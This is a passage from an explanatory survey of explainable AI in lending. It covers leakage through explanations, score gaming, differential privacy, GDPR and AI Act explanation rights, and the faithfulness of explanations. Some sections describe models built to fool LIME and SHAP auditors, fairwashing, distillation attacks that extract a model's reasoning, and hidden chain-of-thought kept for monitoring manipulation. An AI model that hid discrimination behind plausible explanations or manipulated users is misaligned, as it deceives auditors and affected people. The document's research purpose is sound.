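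Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs does not always keep it private. In a 2022 study by Duddu and Boutet, explanations revealed information about attributes such as race and sex even when those attributes were not among the model's inputs, because other inputs were correlated with them.

### Why no type of explanation is always unsafe

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that "no explanation family is uniformly unsafe" and that no defence works everywhere. Smoothed gradients were as useful as raw ones for copying Milli's networks, but some processed gradients were much less useful in another attack on harder images. Counterfactuals exposed whether a record was in the training data for the home-equity dataset, but hardly at all for some of the other datasets. SHAP values allow exact reconstruction for a linear model but only an estimate for many other models.

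The risk therefore depends on what the attacker wants, what they already know and how they get the explanation. A bank that checks only the explanations it sends out may miss other ways an attacker can get one. An outsider who can query the model can often use LIME to produce explanations that the bank never released. An attacker may also steal a report that the bank properly sent to someone else, and limiting the number of queries does not prevent this.

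More detail increases the risk only if an attack needs that kind of detail, so better design may reduce the risk. Oksuz and colleagues list one method, Faithful Defense, that gives accurate logical reasons for decisions while revealing less about where the decision changes.

### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant may also use an explanation to get a better score without becoming a better borrower. *Strategic Classification* (2015) calls this gaming, which it defines as using methods that are not dishonest or against the rules but give someone an unintended advantage. It links gaming to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Lenders often cite gaming as a reason to keep credit scoring secret.

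Suppose two applicants learn that they need to cut their debt ratio from 0.6 to 0.2. One pays off most of their debt. The other pays off the recorded debt with an informal loan from a relative, which the bank cannot see. Both now qualify, but only the first owes less. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what each causes. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome the bank cares about, while improvement changes both.

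This difference affects what a bank can safely disclose. If the model relies on things that cause people to repay, such as how much they owe, an explanation can encourage applicants to become safer borrowers. If it relies on something that only correlates with repayment, such as the time of day when people apply, applicants can easily change it and make the model less accurate. Secrecy would protect the second model, but choosing better inputs would reduce the need for it.

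Even good inputs leave some room for gaming. If applicants can add up to 0.5 points by rearranging their finances, the bank could raise the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 so that nobody with a true score below 0 gets through. But an applicant with a true score of 0.3 who rearranges nothing would then be refused a loan they deserved.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a higher cut-off can also encourage applicants to improve. Applicants choose between manipulating their figures and really improving, and a lender that anticipates this choice sets a higher cut-off than one that ignores it. However, a lender that ignores the choice and only equalises its decisions between groups can leave a disadvantaged group with less reason to improve.

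Another approach is to choose at random between two decision rules, so that applicants cannot be sure which figure to change. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random mixture is never worse than the best fixed rule. In its experiments, mixing two decision trees helped when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. But if a bank did this, two identical applicants could get different decisions, and an applicant could follow the advice in an explanation and then be judged by the other rule.

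These results depend on assumptions about how difficult or expensive it is for people to change their figures. They show how gaming could make disclosure harmful, but not how many real borrowers would game the system.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a system releases. Apart from a small allowance for failure, it guarantees that for any possible result:

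probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, but at ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Developers usually meet this guarantee by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn real patterns.

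Ezzeddine and colleagues measured the downside on two datasets, the brain signals and a set of Wi-Fi readings used to predict which building someone is in. The table also shows the accuracy of the membership attack on the brain-signal model.

| | No differential privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, brain signals | 96% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| Model accuracy, Wi-Fi readings | 100% | 86% | 81% | 75% | 40% |
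| Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | 58% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 26% |
| Attack accuracy with counterfactuals | 77% | 68% | 74% | 79% | 43% |

The loss of accuracy was moderate for one model and ruinous for the other. An attack accuracy of only 26% is not clear evidence of protection, because an attacker who reversed those yes-or-no guesses would be right 74% of the time. With counterfactuals, the attack was about as accurate at ε = 3 as with no protection.

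That last result seems to conflict with a basic property of differential privacy, which is that nothing calculated only from a protected model can weaken its guarantee. The likely reason is that Ezzeddine and colleagues used the original training data to build their counterfactual generator, so the guarantee covered the model but not the explanations. A bank that wants full protection also has to apply differential privacy to the data behind the explanations.

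Differential privacy made little difference to how far the counterfactuals were from the original cases or how many inputs they changed. But a small change that reverses the decision of a model with 40% accuracy is still poor advice, so the counterfactuals did not necessarily remain useful. The researchers did not test the explanations on people.

The guarantee also covers only certain records. Protecting past borrowers does not protect a new applicant whose SHAP chart reveals their income, or stop a rival from copying the model.

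### Changing or restricting the explanations

Changing the explanation itself can protect privacy with a smaller trade-off. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. With the usual settings, the explanations leaked up to 74.9% more information about which images were in the training data than earlier research had found. Adding noise, limiting extreme values and masking parts of the explanations reduced this leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average, according to technical measures.

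Such changes protect against specific attacks. In a different study that Oksuz and colleagues review, altering explanations reduced the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point. Protecting only one type of output can also fail. One defence added noise to a model's confidence scores, but membership attacks remained highly effective because the attackers could still use the explanations.

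The bank could also give each applicant only one counterfactual, or round its figures. Either would give a rival less information but leave the applicant with fewer or vaguer options. The bank could watch for unusual numbers of queries, but Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack needs so few queries that it can look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Reports the bank has already issued need ordinary data protection, such as encryption, restricted access and a deletion date.

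### Why AI companies show summaries of reasoning

The risk of copying also affects how much of a language model's chain of thought users see. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own systems, but a rival can use it without permission. The full reasoning is especially useful for distillation because the new model can learn the steps as well as the answers. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) notes that training on reasoning produces substantially better results than training on final answers alone.

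OpenAI hid the full text of its o1 models' reasoning when it introduced them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives competitive advantage as one reason, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate users. The company argued that for monitoring to work, it must not train the model to make its reasoning conform to policies or users' preferences, but it did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and offered a summary written by a model instead.

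Anthropic's stated reasons focus more on copying. Its documentation says that it shows users at most a summary of the chain of thought, never the raw text, and a support page says that it encrypts the full version to prevent distillation. Google likewise reports that it typically summarises its Gemini models' reasoning before showing it to users, and that people trying to copy the models have sought the full version.

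Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced training data on a large scale, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says it targeted coding and the use of software tools, which are outputs a company cannot hide from paying customers.

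Hiding a model's reasoning protects it only partly, because rivals can still learn from its answers and summaries. It also prevents honest users from checking each step, and they may pay for text they cannot read. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the company charged for the full reasoning of its Claude 4 models even though it returned only a summary. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, its officers could compare the summary with the decision but could not check the steps in between for a misread income or a wrong sum.

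## Conflicts between stakeholders

Many of the opposing effects of explanations fall on different groups, so that one benefits and another is harmed. For example, a bank may limit what it tells applicants to stop rivals from copying its model, but applicants then learn less about its decisions.

| Stakeholder | What they gain from explanations | What they risk | Whom they conflict with |
|---|---|---|---|
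| Developers | Help in finding faults | Rivals copy the model, and others can trace faults to them | Regulators and affected people, who want more detail |
| Owners | Acceptance of the system and evidence that it is lawful | Copying, gaming, and lawsuits based on the reasons they give | Affected people and regulators |
| Expert users | A way to check the output | Slower work, overreliance, and blame for errors they could have noticed | Owners, who want quick decisions |
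| Affected people | Grounds to contest a decision or a way to change it | Exposure of private data, and reassurance or advice that misleads them | Owners, and sometimes other affected people |
| Regulators | Evidence of unlawful treatment | Approving a system because its explanations look fair | Owners and developers, and affected people who want secrets that regulators must keep |

Some conflicts arise within a group. A loan applicant and a past borrower whose record helped train the model are both affected people, but a more detailed explanation for the applicant may reveal information about the borrower. Loan officers can also have different interests from the bank that employs them. Checking an explanation takes time, and a bank that sets quotas may not give its officers enough. If a loan then goes bad, the bank can blame the officer for missing a warning sign that the explanation showed.

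The bank and the applicant also share some interests. If a clerical error led the bank to refuse a good borrower, both gain from finding the error. Whether they find it may depend on which explanation the bank gives.

### Choosing among true explanations

Under the original loan formula, the bank could truthfully give the refused applicant "missed payments" or "income too low" as the reason, because a large enough change in either would reverse the decision.

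Suppose both missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, and the applicant would get the loan without them. If the letter mentions the missed payments, the applicant can spot the mistake and contest the refusal. But a letter that mentions only income, though entirely true, gives them no reason to check their payment record, and they may spend years trying to double their income.

The bank may prefer to send the less useful letter, because disputes over payment records take up staff time and few people dispute their own income. Similarly, it can keep income out of a SHAP chart by comparing the applicant only with people on the same income. It could also run several explanation methods and send whichever result suits it.

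In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a situation adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. They argue that post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to serve the aims of transparency laws in such situations, because the provider can exploit the ambiguity.

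### How explanations expose unfairness and excuse it

Suppose the bank also subtracts 0.5 points from anyone who lives in a particular district, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. A resident with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.6 and no missed payments scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the bank refuses the loan. It could explain this in either of two ways:

- Outside that district, the applicant would have got the loan.
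- With an income of 32.5, the applicant would have got the loan.

Both statements are true. The one about the district exposes what may be unlawful discrimination, while the one about income makes the refusal look like an ordinary financial decision.

A bank can do the same on a larger scale when it explains its whole model to a regulator. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this practice in *Fairwashing* (2019), defining it as creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches many short lists of if-then rules for one that closely imitates an unfair model but treats groups more equally. In tests on income and reoffending data, it found lists that agreed with most of the unfair model's decisions but appeared considerably fairer.

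In an invented example, a bank's model judges 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The bank presents a simple rule as an explanation of the model. The rule makes the same decisions as the model, except that it refuses some people in group A whom the model approved and approves the same number in group B whom the model refused.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Agreement with the model |
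|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 20 points | – |
| A rule that differs on 50 people | 325 (65%) | 275 (55%) | 10 points | 95% |
| A rule that differs on 100 people | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) | 0 points | 90% |

If the groups are the same size, a rule can hide the whole gap in approval rates by disagreeing with the model on a share of applicants equal to half the gap. A regulator who took 90% agreement as proof that an explanation is faithful could therefore miss a gap of 20 percentage points. That is the largest gap the bank could hide at that level of agreement, and a short, readable rule may hide less on real data. A gap in approval rates does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their debts, but a regulator who never sees the gap will not investigate its cause.

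In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how misleading explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then explained it with rules that left both out and relied on correlated inputs instead. The rules still matched most of the model's decisions. People with knowledge of the field were far more likely to trust the model if they saw these rules than if they saw that it used race and gender.

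Standard explanation methods offer limited protection against models built to hide discrimination. LIME and the common version of SHAP test a model on artificial variants of a case, which often do not resemble real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected these variants. The models discriminated in real cases but based their answers to the variants on a harmless input, so the explanations could point to that input instead.

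These early experiments showed that deception was possible, but not that companies practised it. Aïvodji and colleagues' *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that a misleading set of rules can rationalise later decisions as well as those it was built to explain. To help auditors detect such deception, *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that compares how closely the explanation matches the model in different groups. In the invented example, all the explanation's errors about group A are mistaken refusals and all its errors about group B are mistaken approvals, a pattern that an honest approximation would be unlikely to produce.

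That test needs the model's real decisions for both groups. A regulator who has them can also calculate the approval rates of 70% and 50% without any explanation. Fairwashing is therefore most dangerous for people who see only the explanation, as applicants refused by the bank usually do.

### A refused phone contract

The law can make a firm explain itself against its wishes. The leading European example is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

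CK turned to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information about automated decisions. D&B had already sent CK a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards it. It went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything more.

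In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B, because this information did not let CK understand how the firm had reached the score. D&B still disclosed nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK challenged them in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed:

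- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court had reason to think a check was necessary, because D&B's information showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month.

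### What the court required

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. D&B had to make the explanation concise and easy to understand, even if the calculation was complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the actual assessment differed from the score D&B had sent, D&B also had to explain the difference.

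A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, such as the list of scores. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

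The judgment eases the conflict by giving different information to different people. CK receives a short account that a layperson can follow, while an authority with the formula can check whether it is true. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, approves of explaining how changes in the data would affect the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to the protected logic. They depend on an authority with the time and expertise to examine it. A firm may also have several truthful counterfactuals to choose from, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing among them.

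### How courts have applied the ruling

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, explains that the CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court. The Vienna court therefore had to decide what D&B must tell CK. The interpretation also binds other national courts, and several have since had to decide what obligations a credit agency has to the people it scores.

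Some authorities expect detailed explanations. In March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, told the trade association for financial services that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth went further. It required the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the weights of its inputs and held that trade secrecy did not prevent this. The court also awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

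In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden considered the case of someone with a SCHUFA score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind that score, and that its usual generic explanation was not enough. SCHUFA reformed its score in 2026, and PwC Legal links the reforms to concerns about transparency that grew after the EU rulings.

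The Datenschutzbehörde has also acted against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating led an energy supplier to reject a customer. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that brought the complaint, reported that the authority found the rating unlawful and ordered both companies to explain their decisions. The ruling was not final, and noyb expected an appeal.

Other rulings make the right harder to use. A person has it only if there was an automated decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, applied this strictly in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court dismissed the agency's challenge,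 partly because such companies may automatically refuse credit when a score is poor. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about the man based on the score, and the possibility of one was not enough.

This creates a difficulty for people who suspect that a score has harmed them. To get information from the company, they have to show that the score mattered, but they may need that information to show it. The Bayreuth court eased this by presuming that a company that pays for SCHUFA's scores relies heavily on them, unless SCHUFA proves otherwise. PayTechLaw describes a ruling in Leipzig that went further and required only an abstract risk of such influence. In another German case published in 2025, however, the court let the company that calculated the score rely on trade secrecy to protect its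 algorithm. The outcome for an applicant may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided a second scoring case on the same day. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court treated a person's score as personal data, but not the general economic statistics used to calculate it. People therefore cannot obtain those statistics through their right to see their own data. The court did not decide whether the separate duty to explain the logic of a decision might cover the statistics.

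### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

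| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever is responsible for processing the data, such as a credit agency | Whoever uses the system to make the decision, such as a bank |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including a score on which another company relies heavily | Those based on a listed system's output, even if a person makes the final decision |
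| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person also considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Practical effect | Already in force | From 2 December 2027, with exceptions for older systems |

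Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help. It could also cause friction between companies. A bank that buys scores from a supplier may have to explain a decision without knowing how the supplier calculates them.

The date in the table reflects a recent change. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties attached to them. It did not amend or postpone Article 86. The right therefore exists in law, but no system yet counts as high-risk. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed change, officials explained that provisions such as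 Article 86 could already apply but would have no practical effect until the definition of high-risk systems applied.

Even then, many people may have to wait. The Omnibus exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, unless the design changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring model could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, which gives it a reason not to replace the model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

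The gap is smaller for consumer loans than for other decisions. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers request a clear explanation when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of their data. Job applicants have no such directive. If a recruiter rejects an applicant partly because of a system's score, the GDPR right may not apply because a person made the decision, and Article 86 has no practical effect yet.

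### Whether explanations serve affected people

These rights assume that explanations help the people who receive them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) dispute this in *The Case Against Explainability*. They ask why the law makes judges and officials give reasons, and identify four purposes:

1. Having to give reasons leads to better and fairer decisions.
2. Reasons support due process, which includes the chance to challenge a decision.
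3. Reasons show that a human being exercised judgement.
4. Reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily if they hear why someone made it.

They argue that giving reasons works largely through its effect on the human who decides. A judge who cannot justify a ruling in writing may reconsider it, but a lending model's decision does not change when a separate method explains it to the applicant. On their account, explanations for end users therefore fail at the first three purposes or are unsuited to them, but are very good at the fourth. Explanations could then persuade people to accept decisions they ought to challenge, and language models could make those explanations even more persuasive. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do affected people more harm than good.

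The evidence on persuasion is less alarming than this argument suggests. Explanations have only a weak average association with trust, and in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the most persuasive wording did not produce the most reliance. But the participants in that experiment judged cases about other people. An applicant rejected by a bank has more at stake and usually cannot compare the explanation with the model, so the results may not apply.

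The main reply is that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU based its judgment on this point, holding that the GDPR rights to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it would not fully serve their purpose if people could not first understand the decision. Wachter and colleagues had likewise intended counterfactual explanations partly to give people grounds for contesting a decision.

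In the loan example, an applicant could object that the missed payments belong to someone else, that the deduction for their district is unlawful, or that they missed the payments while in hospital. To make any of these objections, they need to know which facts counted against them. They could not learn this from general information about how the bank built and tested its model.

The reply also weakens the claim that reasons have no effect on the decision-maker, because the bank's staff can reconsider even if the model stays the same. If the bank has to tell applicants that it deducts points for living in a certain district, its managers may decide to drop the deduction before anyone complains. But this depends on the bank having to disclose the deduction, rather than being free to give a more convenient reason that is also true.

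Both sides can find support in the phone contract case. The information that D&B gave CK was of little use as an explanation and may have been misleading, as critics of explainability would expect. But because it conflicted with the refusal, it also gave the Vienna court grounds to suspect that something was wrong. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the first court ruling against D&B, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long.

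Bordt and colleagues suggest that lawmakers can often achieve the aims of explanation requirements better by other means. For example, regulators could audit a system's decisions directly. In the fairwashing example, an audit would reveal the 20-percentage-point gap however the bank explained its model. But an applicant would not learn from an audit of approval rates that the bank had recorded someone else's missed payments under their name.

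## How the effects influence one another and why they persist

A bank that fixes one problem with its explanations can make another worse. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) looked for such side effects among five aims: fairness, privacy, explainability, resistance to manipulated inputs, and honest reporting of uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs, Cresswell found examples of each aim harming the other. For instance, training with differential privacy limits the influence of unusual records, which can make a model less accurate for small groups. Cresswell deliberately collected only harmful examples, so the review shows that side effects can occur between any two of these aims, but not how often they do.

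### Shorter explanations omit more

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. But a smaller explanation can include fewer of the factors that mattered.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measured such omissions in 75 language models. Like Cheah and colleagues, they inserted words into questions and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. In one case, calling a building "greyish" changed a model's answer about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation did not mention the word.

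The researchers also asked some of the models for explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations can include more of the words that mattered, but also more that did not. This is a serious drawback if few words matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of the model Qwen 2.5, or 14 in every 1,000. Suppose that concise explanations mention 40% of the influential words and 5% of the others, and comprehensive ones mention 80% and 30%:

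| Explanation | Influential words mentioned, out of 14 | Other words mentioned, out of 986 |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 6 | 49 |
| Comprehensive | 11 | 296 |

The comprehensive explanations miss three influential words instead of eight, but they mix the other 11 with almost 300 words that made no difference. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, so the trade-off depends partly on the model.

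Siegel and colleagues did not test readers, so their results do not show what length of explanation people understand best. Shortening explanations may not always help. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) cites research in which people understood a software agent best when its explanations were both accurate and complete.

### Noise for privacy can make explanations less faithful

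Privacy noise hides individual records by blurring the relationship between inputs and outputs, the same relationship that an explanation has to describe. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of noise affects explanations. They trained five language models on texts from three sources, using both the originals and versions that a privacy method had rewritten. To test the faithfulness of feature attributions, they measured how much a prediction changed when they removed the words rated most important, and how well those words alone supported it.

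Their published scores combine accuracy (A) and faithfulness (F) in different proportions, so simple algebra can separate the two. For news articles without noise:

0.25A + 0.75F = 0.713 and 0.75A + 0.25F = 0.830

This gives A = 0.89 and F = 0.65. The table shows the same calculation for one of the rewriting methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Texts | Measure | No noise | Mild noise | Strong noise |
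|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| News articles | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Film reviews | Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Company reviews | Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Company reviews | Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Strong noise more than halved faithfulness for news articles and film reviews. Mild noise made almost no difference for news but reduced faithfulness for film reviews, perhaps because these averaged only nine words and had fewer redundant words. Some of the drop under strong noise may come from damage to the models, since a model whose accuracy is close to chance has little confidence to lose when words are removed. The higher accuracy for company reviews under mild noise is not good evidence that noise helps, because the scores without noise varied widely between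 the five models.

Other studies disagree on how privacy techniques affect the faithfulness of explanations. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that faithfulness stayed mostly stable, but Cresswell cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues in which it deteriorated severely across many models and kinds of data. The amount of noise, and whether developers add it to the data, the model or the explanation, may explain much of the difference.

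The choice of measure matters too. Ben Hmida and colleagues reported that explanations lost little usefulness when protected, but they measured usefulness by stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A saliency map that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable but useless.

In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) found a link between a model's privacy and the consistency and length of its explanations. They studied random forests, which combine many decision trees by majority vote, and explained each prediction with a list of conditions taken from selected trees. They compared the explanations from models trained with and without differential privacy. With 10 trees, the inputs named in the two explanations overlapped by 39% to 87%. With 1,000 trees, they overlapped by at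 least 88%, largely because the explanations had become longer and named more inputs. Adding trees to keep explanations consistent under differential privacy would therefore make them harder to read.

The strongest privacy settings also made the explanations less precise, meaning that other cases matching an explanation were less likely to get the same prediction. On three of the four datasets, the models without differential privacy already resisted the membership attack, so the noise had drawbacks but added little measurable protection.

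### Convincing explanations can hide what is missing

An explanation that becomes less faithful may look just as convincing. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective*, explanations based on rules or examples often persuaded people to follow predictions even when the predictions were wrong. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) argues that plausible but unfaithful explanations from language models can make users overconfident, but it measured only faithfulness, not the effect on users. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues showed that more persuasive wording does not always increase reliance.

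Privacy noise plausibly increases overreliance by making explanations less faithful but no less convincing. So far this is only an argument, because neither Dhaini's group nor Allana's tested its explanations on people, although Allana's group recommends doing so.

### Why the tensions last

Some tensions are unavoidable because information that helps one reader can also be used by others. In an example from Allana and colleagues, a small random forest predicts that Carol, a bank customer, will repay. The explanation is that she is female, has paid on time for three months and had a bill below $434.50 two months ago. From this, Carol can learn what counted in her favour, and a regulator can see that the model uses sex. Anyone who wants to game the model can also learn an exact threshold. A better explanation method could not prevent this, because Carol can pass on any threshold she is shown.

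Fairness and privacy conflict in a similar way, because a bank usually needs sensitive data about people's sex or ethnicity to check whether it treats groups equally. Cresswell wants theorists to prove which aims cannot be reconciled, so that developers know when to compromise and when to look for a better method.

Other tensions depend on design, as the experiments with apartment prices and mazes showed. Ben Hmida and colleagues showed that some privacy leaks also depend on settings. On one set of images, their attack used SHAP explanations to identify 5% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Different settings reduced the share identified to zero with almost no change in stability. For Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, the share fell from 45% to 14%.

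Conflicting interests would remain even with perfect tools, because the bank could still choose which true reason to give an applicant. Sanderson and colleagues suggest partial transparency, in which a company discloses more to the parties it trusts most, such as an auditor, but this does not change what the bank wants applicants to know. Cresswell advises developers to work with a system's users and the people it will judge to rank their aims before building it. A ranking makes the compromise explicit, but the compromise will still leave some of those people worse off.

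A tension can last for more than one reason. For example, better design can reduce, but not eliminate, what a counterfactual explanation reveals about a bank's lending rule, and the bank and its applicants will still disagree about how much it should reveal.

### Whether people learn from feedback

The conflict between helpful explanations and overreliance might shrink with use if people could learn when to trust a system, but most experiments give them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks with no practice, and only ten studies gave feedback on whether answers were right.

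Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which compares people and AI working together with whichever does better alone:

g = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

A positive value means the combination did better than either alone. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true values.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
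|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people who got explanations but no feedback made about three fewer correct decisions per 100 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is compatible with Haag's finding that explanations slightly improve decisions on average, because Haag compared people using AI with explanations to people using AI without them.

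Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) in studies with explanations, but made no clear difference in studies without them. This may be because explanations let people connect a result with the factors behind the AI's prediction. For example, a loan officer who repeatedly sees loans go bad when the applicants' scores relied mainly on income can learn to doubt such scores.

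The evidence is still tentative. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. No study varied feedback within the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features one at a time. Feedback also does not guarantee that explanations will help, since Marusich and colleagues gave it after every decision and still found no measurable gain in accuracy from explanations.

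Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, which is a particular problem in lending. A loan can take years to go bad, and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### When the model changes

What people learn about a system can also become outdated. Sanderson and colleagues point out that models may lose accuracy as conditions change, so developers need to retrain them, and that careless retraining can change a system's behaviour in unintended ways.

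Updating a model can make a true explanation useless. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that an income of 60 would be enough under the original formula. The applicant finds a better job and applies again, but the bank has since adopted the revised formula, which penalizes missed payments more heavily. The new score is 1 + 2.4 − 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.6, so the bank refuses the loan again.

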